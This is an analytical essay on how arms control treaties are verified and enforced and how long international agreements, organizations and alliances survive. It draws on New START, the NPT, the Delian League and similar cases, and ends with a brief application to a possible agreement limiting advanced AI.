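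The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers from space. Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to track. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded the right to inspect any place at any time, until officials realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

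Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programs had ended, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office protected Saddam's life while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that his officials worried about this. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

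The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory addresses major cases. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they judge how dangerous inspections were partly from what leaders thought at the time. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s largely because they decided their generals had exaggerated the risks. The claim that full inspections would have prevented the Iraq war is also doubtful, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) argues that we should first ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all.

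### Who catches cheats and who punishes them

Four treaties show how much these arrangements can differ.

| Treaty | Who looks for cheating | Who can punish it | Most serious known violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2011–2026) | The United States and Russia watch each other | The other side | Russia blocks inspections and withholds data |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (since 1970) | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN Security Council, or states acting alone | North Korea works on a bomb while a member |
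| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | A permanent inspectorate in The Hague | Members by vote, the Security Council, or states acting alone | Syria hides and uses chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (since 1975) | Members' own intelligence services | Security Council, or states acting alone | The Soviet Union runs a huge secret program |

### New START and the Shenzhen summit

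New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could have 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed. This total was meant to slow any attempt to expand quickly beyond the treaty's limits.

Satellite images can show silos and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile, so each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape," according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). The two countries also exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, had a joint commission for disputes, and promised not to interfere with each other's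 satellites.

Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped by mutual agreement in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. This response was proportionate, but it left both countries knowing less about each other's nuclear forces. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that later American reports found no large breach of the treaty's limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

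New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russian president Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump called this a "good idea," but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and his officials wanted limits on China too. China refused to join talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does.

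According to the Federation of American Scientists, if both countries fully loaded every missile and bomber, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The countries could arm bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to American submarines would take many months.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The nuclear section of their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has only two sentences. It repeats a statement the three countries made with Britain and France in 2022, that nobody can win a nuclear war or should ever fight one. It also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but includes no cuts or timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'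 from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December, Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations.

As a modest next step, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2026) proposes in *The 700 Club* that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in September 2022, and Lewis puts China at about 492. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, so the pledge wouldn't need inspectors, which makes it the sort of deal that is more likely under Coe and Vaynman's model. But it would let each country put more warheads on its missiles. Limits on warheads would be harder to agree on, because the United States and Russia have around 4,000 each and China has just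 over 600. Checking those limits would also take inspections that go beyond any China has accepted.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between unequal members. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

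Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi program, the agency drew up a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit and take samples at undeclared sites. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the same five nuclear powers can veto a response.

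Soon after inspectors first visited North Korea in 1992, samples indicated that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused access to two suspicious sites and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel and new reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea withdrew from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed increasingly harsh sanctions, but North Korea now has several dozen warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions. The other members of the treaty knew about the problem for a decade but could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it, so better detection would have helped little.

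In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some under inspection. The following February, *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) was still urging Iran to let inspectors back into its most important sites. The bombing may deter some governments from seeking a bomb, but it also gives them reason to fear that inspections could help an attacker choose targets.

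This dispute helped prevent agreement at the treaty's 2026 review conference. On May 22, after four weeks of talks, the conference president announced that the members could not agree on a final document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The treaty remains in force, and Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes.

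### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of it under inspection. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, and the target has no right to refuse. The host can protect its secrets by covering equipment, putting away papers and logging off computers. The organization's executive council can block an unreasonable request by a three-quarters vote. These rules solve Coe and Vaynman's problem in principle, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish and might face a demand in return.

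Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its program. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Russia vetoed the renewal of one investigative team's mandate, so the treaty's members voted to let its inspectorate identify those responsible. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018, but neither the strikes nor the treaty penalties made Bashar al-Assad's government fully disclose its program. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

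The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty, but within two years of signing, it had created Biopreparat, which hid weapons research behind civilian drug and vaccine work. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

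American intelligence suspected the truth, but the scale of the program became clear only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments complained mostly in private because they didn't want to endanger their improving relations with Moscow. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program's existence in 1992. The three countries agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon broke down, and nobody punished Russia. This supports a complaint by NIPP (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect negotiations.

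Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheating while exposing commercial secrets and biodefense work. Inspection is difficult because a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts no deal in these circumstances, so it doesn't explain why the convention exists. States may sign anyway, some because they have no use for the weapons and others because they expect to get away with cheating.

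### Whether treaties change what states do

Skeptics suspect that treaties mostly record what governments would have done anyway. NIPP doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which would explain why the NPT treats its members so unequally.

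Biological weapons fit the skeptics' view well. The United States renounced them in 1969, before the treaty, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty but kept its weapons program. Chemical weapons are a mixed case. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old stockpile, but the army was building new chemical weapons to replace it and stopped only as a ban came closer. Syria gave up most of its stockpile because it feared an attack, but the convention provided inspectors and a procedure that both Russia and the United States could accept.

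Other evidence suggests that limits do restrain states. During the naval treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while they kept building other arms. A general shortage of money would probably have reduced both, though states may have shifted some of their rivalry to weapons the treaties didn't limit. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) says that agreements between the superpowers arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. The 1991 START treaty led to the removal of roughly 80% of the world's strategic nuclear weapons, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* (2026), but the Soviet Union collapsed in the same year, so the reduction can't be attributed to the treaty alone.

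The NPT's effect is hard to measure because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No such correction can fully account for what governments privately want, but the result is some evidence that the treaty does more than attract countries that were never interested in these weapons.

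New START offers more direct evidence. To comply, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, and Russia is thought to have removed warheads from some of its missiles. Russia stayed close to the warhead limit for much of 2024, although it could have loaded hundreds more. In July 2025, Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the tubes once the treaty expired. It would have had little reason to do this if the limits hadn't been constraining the navy. Some American officials want more warheads because of China rather than Russia, but that also counts against the skeptics, since the treaty would then have been preventing a buildup the United States wanted for other reasons.

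## How long treaties and international organizations last

New START seems to have restrained both of its members, but it lasted only 15 years. Limits on a dangerous technology might have to last much longer. Nobody keeps a full record of when treaties stop working, so the best evidence comes from international organizations, military alliances and national constitutions, which are closely related to treaties.

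### Why the average age at death misleads

*What kills international organisations?* (Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) counts 561 international organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent staff. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist.

The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. About 22% of them ended within ten years of founding, and 51% within twenty. The 23-year average is not how long a new organization can expect to last, because it leaves out the 343 organizations that still existed.

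The average age of organizations that have shut down understates how long organizations last, because any founded recently can only have shut down young. Suppose governments founded ten organizations 50 years ago. Four have shut down, at an average age of 23, and six still operate. Together the ten have operated for 392 years (4 × 23 + 6 × 50), or 98 years for each shutdown. If the risk of shutting down is constant, a new organization of this kind can be expected to last about 98 years.

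The hazard rate is a better starting point. It is the chance that an arrangement existing at the start of a period ends during it. If the hazard rate stays at h per decade, the chance of surviving n decades is (1 − h)^n. About 29% of existing organizations ended in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s, and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

| Deaths per decade | Chance of lasting a century | Time until survival is a coin flip |
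|---|---|---|
| 5% (1980s) | 60% | 135 years |
| 18% (1990s) | 14% | 35 years |
| 29% (1940s) | 3% | 20 years |
| 0.7% | 93% | About 1,000 years |

An even chance of lasting a thousand years therefore requires a hazard rate about seven times lower than in the 1980s, a quiet decade.

Real centuries include both quiet decades and terrible ones. An organization has a 33% chance of surviving a century with eight decades like the 1980s and two like the 1940s. Removing all risk from the eight quiet decades would raise that chance to only 50%, so anyone who wants an agreement to last should worry mainly about how it would get through a crisis.

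The risk also seems to fall with age. Survival chances drop quickly in an organization's first three decades and level off at around 50 years. This could happen even if no organization gets sturdier, because fragile ones tend to die first. Suppose half of all organizations have a 40% risk of dying per decade and the other half have a 5% risk. About 23% of the whole group will die in the first decade, but only 8% of those still alive will die in the sixth, because most of the fragile ones will already have gone.

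Governments founded 24 of the organizations before 1900, and 11 of them were still operating in 2015, which implies that each had, on average, no more than about a 7% chance of shutting down per decade. The survivors include the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874). Countries have little reason to leave either, because they all want their letters and calls to get through.

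### Deaths that come together

On November 14, 1936, Nazi Germany withdrew from the international commissions that managed shipping on the Danube, Elbe, Oder and Rhine. The commissions for the first three rivers never met again. The Rhine commission still operates and is the oldest international organization in the world.

Wars and upheavals have ended many international organizations at about the same time. Of the 47 that existed on the eve of World War I, 16 ended during the war or the decade after it. Of the 31 that survived, 18 also survived World War II. The organizations that survived the first war had on average twice as many members as those that did not, and technical organizations fared best. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that, over the two centuries, security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. In an earlier version of the analysis, the higher risk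 for security organizations was statistically significant only when replacement by a successor counted as survival. European organizations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, but global organizations also tend to have more members, so it is hard to tell how much their reach protects them.

Between 1970 and 2014, international organizations whose members suffered more financial crises were less likely to cease to exist, perhaps because those members needed the organizations' help.

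Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, put much less weight on outside events. In their sample of 150 organizations, only the size of the permanent staff clearly predicted death. Organizations with many staff lasted longer, while wars between members and economic trouble had no significant effect. Both findings could be right, since shocks may explain when organizations die and staff size may explain which ones survive. But governments also give more staff to organizations they value, so adding staff wouldn't necessarily save an agreement its members no longer wanted.

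Shared shocks matter a great deal for polycentric governance, which relies on several overlapping bodies in case one fails. Suppose three such bodies face a 10% chance of a major crisis in any decade. In a crisis, each has an 80% chance of collapsing; otherwise, each has a 5% chance. The overall risk to each body is 12.5% per decade. If those risks were independent, all three would collapse in the same decade only 0.2% of the time. Because the crisis hits them together, it happens about 5% of the time. Extra bodies still reduce the risk of losing them all, but by far less than they would if the risks were independent.

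### Successors and zombies

How many organizations have died depends on what counts as death. Of the 218 counted as dead, successors replaced 61 and other organizations absorbed or merged with 40. Counting these 101 as survivors lowers the share that died from 39% to 21%. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) use a slightly different list and a similar rule, and find that 140 of 534 organizations, or 26%, died.

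They also separate major organizations from minor ones, counting an organization as major if it has at least 50 staff, strong powers to settle disputes, or at least half of the world's states as members. Only 10% of the major organizations died, compared with 33% of the rest. When they checked the records by hand, they found a few more deaths, which raises the figure for major organizations to about 14%. None of the 11 organizations that met all three conditions had died.

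The deaths they added include the League of Nations, which the original data treated as replaced by the United Nations. The League had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. It was supposed to prevent another world war, and a successor founded after that war couldn't make up for the failure. For someone studying diplomacy, though, the UN may well be a continuation of the League.

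When a successor replaces an agreement that restrains competition, the agreement should count as having survived only if its limits stayed in force during the handover. The World Trade Organization meets this standard because it took over its predecessor's trade rules in 1995 without a break. Security organizations are less likely than technical bodies to have successors, because they tend to end in upheavals that also destroy the reason for cooperating, while members of technical bodies often just want a better version of the organization.

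Some organizations that count as alive do very little. The political scientist Julia Gray proposes judging organizations by comparing their current meetings and activities with their past ones. In an earlier study of international economic organizations since 1950, Gray classified about 52% as working, 10% as essentially dead, and 38% as "zombies", which continue to operate without making progress toward their goals. The Arab Maghreb Union, for instance, still had a secretariat in 2022, although its members had not held a full meeting since 2007.

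If the same proportions held for organizations of every kind, only about 35% of those founded since 1815 would still exist and function. This estimate is crude because it combines two different samples. A zombie organization could be worse than a dead one if some members keep restraining themselves while others quietly stop.

### Alliances and constitutions

These datasets don't include agreements between two states, but alliances offer some evidence about them. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) traced what happened to 304 two-country alliances signed between 1816 and 1989.

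| How the alliance ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A member broke it or pulled out early | 105 |
| The members negotiated different obligations | 75 |
| It served its purpose or reached its end date | 47 |
| A member lost its independence to an outsider | 33 |
| Still in force in 2001, or renewed with the same main obligations | 44 |

The alliances that ended lasted 9.3 years on average. Those that ran their course were the shortest, so a short alliance wasn't necessarily an unreliable one. But about 40% of the endings were violations. Alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power changed a lot, its political system changed, it found a new ally, or the outside threat faded.

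*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) is more encouraging, reporting that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. It measures what states did when a war triggered those commitments, whereas many of the violations in the table were governments abandoning their alliances in peacetime. The two figures are consistent if governments tend to leave alliances that they don't expect to honor.

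National constitutions are often short-lived too, even though the courts and police behind them should help them last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) estimates that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. At that rate, roughly 30% of surviving constitutions end each decade, about the same as for international organizations in the 1940s. Only 14 of the 900 or so national constitutions ever adopted have reached 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), though many of the others are too young to have done so.

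The main danger, in this account, is the person in charge of the police. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A strong center can enforce rules on everyone else and still throw out the rules that bind itself. (The country usually survives this, which is one reason governments replace constitutions so readily.)

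Constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. A constitution that is much easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is much harder to amend. Debre and Dijkstra found no such benefit from flexible rules in international organizations, perhaps because governments bend those rules informally. Flexibility also has a drawback for an agreement on limits, because members could preserve the agreement by removing the limits.

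### Countries that leave

Agreements can also lose members one at a time. States withdrew from international organizations over 400 times between 1913 and 2022, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* In about one case in six, the organization later died. A single withdrawal didn't raise the risk of death, but several did. When the most powerful country in a region left, the organization was more likely to survive, often because the remaining members agreed to reforms and the country came back.

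This is mildly reassuring for organizations that provide a service, since they can usually carry on after one member leaves. But if the country that leaves an arms limit is the one the others fear, they may have no reason to stay.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows how quickly countries can leave one after another. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and no country left for more than 25 years. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew, and the last withdrawal took effect on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine is still a member but claims to have suspended its obligations until the fighting stops. The UN, Canada and legal experts argue that the treaty doesn't permit this.

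The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice expires remains bound until the fighting ends. The negotiators presumably wanted to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines. The rule did not keep Ukraine to its obligations, and it gives a country that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

More than 160 countries remain in the treaty, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warns that new use and production are undermining it. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can explain very little of this toll, because the first took effect only in the last days of 2025.

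A long period without exits can give false confidence. If the chance of a first exit had been 11% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of none in 26 years. Even an accurate estimate for those years would have been a poor guide to the next few, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how risky the ban was for Russia's neighbors.

### Treaties that ask for little

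Finland and Poland lost very little by giving up mines when mines seemed unnecessary. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that most treaties likewise require only slightly more than states would have done anyway, which is why states usually comply even though punishment is rare. Other scholars had concluded from this compliance that enforcement doesn't matter much. Downs and his coauthors called a treaty deep if it requires a large change in behavior, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting.

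The retaliation model from earlier gives the same result. Suppose two countries each gain 10 points for every unit of pollution the other cuts, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2 points. If both cut x units, each gets 10x − x²/2. A cheater saves the cost of its cut for one round and then loses the agreement's benefits for good. With prompt detection, the smallest discount factor that sustains the agreement is x/20.

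| Cut by each country | Share of the possible gain | Smallest d that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 36% | 0.10 |
| 5 units | 75% | 0.25 |
| 10 units (the best level) | 100% | 0.50 |

Almost any government could keep to the 2-unit deal. If cheating takes four rounds to detect, the smallest workable d rises to 0.56 for the shallow deal and 0.84 for the best one. So when detection is slow or governments are impatient, the deals that survive will tend to be shallow.

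This suggests that the survival statistics overstate how long treaties with deep limits last. The postal and telecommunication unions have lasted since the 19th century partly because they rarely ask a country to give up an advantage over its rivals. It also means that a designer can nearly always make a treaty last longer by making it less useful. The argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol is one exception. It demanded very deep cuts and is almost 40 years old, though trade bans and payments supported it, as Downs and his coauthors would expect.

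### Whether AI agreements belong with these

An agreement to limit advanced AI would have most of the traits associated with short-lived agreements. It would be new, it would deal with security, and it might have only two members that mattered. It would also have to be deep, since a limit that no developer wanted to exceed would be pointless. Large changes in a member's power made alliances more likely to end early, and AI could shift the balance of power faster than any change in the data.

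On the other hand, governments might see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, much as they see a breakdown of the telephone network as a loss to everybody. Obeying limits on AI would then be closer to a technical convenience than a sacrifice. A large inspectorate might also help the limits last. But the evidence for either effect is weak, and it seems safer to start from the figures for security bodies in bad decades than from those for the Universal Postal Union.

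A reasonable first guess is that an agreement has a 25% chance of ending in any given decade. That rate lies between the rates for the 1990s and the 1940s and is a little below the rate for constitutions. It implies a 56% chance of lasting 20 years and a 24% chance of lasting 50. These figures measure only formal survival, so the Biological Weapons Convention, which outlived a huge secret Soviet weapons program, would count as a success.

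All these rates are measured in calendar time, but an agreement's risk of ending may depend more on how quickly conditions change. Agreements end when power, threats and technology shift, and AI could speed up all three. If ten years' worth of such change took place in two, the 25% risk that an agreement ends within a decade would apply every two years, and its chance of lasting a decade would fall from 75% to 24%.

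## How leagues of equals became empires

An alliance can last for decades while one member gradually comes to rule the others. Athens and other Greek cities founded the Delian League in 478 BC to fight Persia, and it lasted 74 years, much longer than most alliances. But well before the end, Athens was taxing its allies, judging their officials and besieging cities that tried to leave.

### From Delos to Athens

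The allies freely chose Athens as their leader because, according to Thucydides in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias. They kept a common treasury on Delos and met there as independent cities to make decisions. But Athens decided which cities would send ships and which would pay, and Athenian officials collected the money, so Athens controlled part of the League's administration from the start.

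The first assessment came to 460 talents. According to *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* (Lambert, 2017), a talent was 6,000 drachmas, and a drachma was a day's wage for a skilled worker. If each of the 200 men on a warship earned a drachma a day, the crew cost a talent a month, and 460 talents could pay the crews of 57 ships for eight months.

Many allies disliked serving far from home and increasingly sent money instead of ships. Plutarch's *Life of Cimon, 11*, written some five centuries later, credits the Athenian general Cimon with encouraging this. While other generals prosecuted cities that failed to send crews, Cimon accepted cash and empty ships, then put Athenians aboard, who trained at the allies' expense and became "lords of their own paymasters." Thucydides, who lived much closer to the events, gives a similar explanation: the allies' money paid for the Athenian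 navy, so allies who rebelled lacked the resources and experience to fight it.

Naxos was the first to leave, in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it until it rejoined. Thucydides reports that Thasos rebelled in 465 over a mine and some markets on the mainland opposite. According to Plutarch (*Life of Cimon* 14), the Athenians captured 33 of its ships, took the city and kept the mines. Sparta had secretly promised to help Thasos by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt by its serfs kept its army at home.

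In 454 Athens moved the League's treasury from Delos to its own acropolis. The League lost its original purpose when the fighting with Persia stopped in about 450, but the payments continued. The Athenian leader Pericles spent some of the money on temples, and his opponents called this an insult to the rest of Greece. According to Plutarch (*Life of Pericles* 12), he replied that Athens owed the allies no account of their money as long as it kept the Persians away.

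Athenian courts gained power over the allies too. Chalkis, a city on the island of Euboea, joined a revolt against Athens, probably in 446. Afterwards its men had to swear to obey the Athenian people, whereas an earlier oath for another city, Erythrai, had promised loyalty to the allies as well. The terms translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian relations with Chalkis* still let Chalkis hold its own officials to account, but provided for an appeal to a court in Athens in cases involving exile, death or loss of civic rights.

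By 431, only Chios and Lesbos still contributed ships. Yet Lambert finds that the average payment had hardly risen since 478, so allies who judged the League by what they paid each year would have had little warning that it was becoming an empire. The big increase came in 425, during a war with Sparta, when Athens raised the total assessment to almost 1,500 talents.

### How the allies lost the power to resist

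Suppose the leader of an alliance has 40 ships and ten allies have 10 each. One by one, each ally gives up its ships and pays the leader to run 10 more.

| Allies that pay instead of sending ships | Leader's ships | Other members' ships combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 |
| 8 | 120 | 20 |

Each switch narrows the gap by 20 ships, because the leader gains 10 and the others lose 10. After three switches, the leader has as many ships as all the others combined. Nobody has broken a rule, and the alliance still has 140 ships, so it looks as strong as ever to its enemies.

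An ally that switches saves itself a lot of trouble and seems to change the balance very little. All the allies benefit from being able to resist the leader, but each would prefer that the others maintain the ships needed to do it. This is the free riding Olson described, and it weakens the restraint on the strongest member.

Once the leader is stronger than the rest combined, leaving becomes much more dangerous. A city that left in 478 would have lost some protection against Persia, but later it could expect an Athenian siege. The leader can also use the common funds for its own purposes, since members who object can no longer stop it.

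Thasos complicates this explanation because it still had a fleet and lost anyway. The other allies didn't come to its aid. In 428, envoys from Mytilene, a city on Lesbos that had just rebelled, told the Spartans why the allies had failed to unite. In the speech Thucydides gives them, they say that too many allies had votes, and that Athens had led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first so that the strong would have nobody left to help them. The envoys argued that an alliance is secure only if its members are equally afraid of one another.

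They wanted Spartan help, so they had every reason to make Athens look bad. But the retaliation model from earlier supports their argument.

Lambert points out that Athens was inclined to take a hard line with its allies almost from the beginning, so describing all this as a slow slide from fairness into tyranny oversimplifies it. Athens was already the strongest member, and the switch from ships to money turned its early lead into one the allies couldn't overcome.

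### Rome, Tenochtitlan and Prussia

Rome took control of its allies without disarming them. In a treaty that tradition dates to 493 BC, Rome and its Latin neighbors promised to defend one another and share plunder equally. By 340, according to the Roman historian Livy, the Latins wanted one of Rome's two consuls and half its senate to be Latin. Rome refused, defeated them and dissolved their league in 338. It then made a separate settlement with each city and barred many of them from trading, intermarrying or holding councils with one another.

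Rome mostly demanded soldiers from its allies, so they stayed armed and experienced. When many of its Italian allies revolted in 91 BC, Rome had to offer them citizenship to end the war. They got far more from their revolt than Naxos had, though they didn't gain independence.

The Aztec Triple Alliance began in about 1428, when Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan allied to overthrow a fourth city in the Valley of Mexico. By the usual account, Tenochtitlan and Texcoco each took two-fifths of the tribute from conquered towns and Tlacopan took one-fifth. Tenochtitlan came to dominate the alliance's wars, and in about 1515 its ruler put his own candidate on the throne of Texcoco. A rival claimant rebelled and later sided with the Spanish invaders. This looks like the Athenian pattern, but most of the evidence comes from colonial writers, and some historians doubt that the three cities were ever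 equals.

The German Confederation, founded in 1815, had 39 members, of which Austria and Prussia were by far the strongest. Their rivalry gave the smaller states some protection because each power could check the other. In June 1866 a majority voted to mobilize the Confederation's forces against Prussia. Distributed enforcement is supposed to work like this, but Prussia won the war in seven weeks. It annexed several of its opponents and shut Austria out of German affairs.

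A pattern like the Delian League's appeared only later, when many small states put their troops under Prussian command. The Prussian king became emperor of a united Germany in 1871.

Paying the leader to do the fighting is therefore only one way allies can lose control of it. Rome cut the links between its allies, and Prussia beat a coalition that had formed in time to resist it.

### Leagues that avoided a ruler

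The Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns in northern Europe, lasted for several centuries without any town becoming its ruler. Lübeck led it, but the League had no standing army, navy or regular budget. When it fought Denmark in the 1360s, the towns supplied their own ships and paid for the war with a temporary toll. The League punished disobedient members mainly by excluding them from trading privileges abroad, which the towns could do without giving anyone a permanent fleet. It expelled Cologne in 1471 for siding with England and readmitted it in 1476. But towns often ignored the League's decisions, and the League faded as larger states grew up around them. Its last general assembly met in 1669.

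The Haudenosaunee Confederacy, also known as the Iroquois, united five nations in what is now New York State, and later a sixth. The Seneca were the largest nation but had only 8 of the 50 council seats, the fewest of the original five. The council worked by consensus, so extra seats would not have let them outvote the others. Each nation kept its own warriors. The council has lasted to the present day, but it couldn't hold its members to a common policy when they disagreed strongly enough. During the American Revolution, the nations couldn't agree on which side to support, and some ended up fighting one another.

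In 377 BC, Athens was recruiting allies against Sparta and needed to convince them that it had changed. The charter of the Second Athenian League, which appears in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, promised that members would keep their own constitutions and be free of garrisons, governors and tribute. Athenians had to give up any property they held in allied territory and could not acquire more, even as security for a loan. Anyone from an allied city could report a violation to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property and give the informer half the proceeds. An Athenian who proposed repealing these promises could be tried by Athens and the allies and sentenced to death or exile.

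Athens kept some of these promises better than others. It soon began asking for "contributions," which a collection of translated sources, *From the End of the Peloponnesian War to the Battle of Ipsus*, lists as "A new name for tribute." In the 350s Athens had a garrison on Andros, a listed member, and paid the troops from these contributions. The decree about the garrison refers to decisions by the allies, so they may have approved the garrison. Athens also sent settlers to Samos and Potidaea, but neither is on the surviving list of members.

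Historians disagree about how serious this was. *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (2016) links the League to a revival of Athenian imperialism. Other historians stress that Athens did not impose governments on its allies and mostly kept its promises.

The revolt of 357 BC is more informative than the charter's wording. Chios, Rhodes, Kos and Byzantium broke away with their own ships and help from Mausolus, who ruled nearby Caria for Persia. Athens fought them for two years, lost, and accepted their independence. The rest of the League continued until Macedon defeated Athens in 338. The bans probably helped by giving members a clear standard for judging Athens, but they held as well as they did largely because Athens was poorer than before and some of its allies could still fight.

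### How often weaker states stop a stronger one

Many scholars of international relations would expect states to combine against a potential ruler before it took over, so that no state stays dominant for long. This is balance-of-power theory, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it held for every century we know about.

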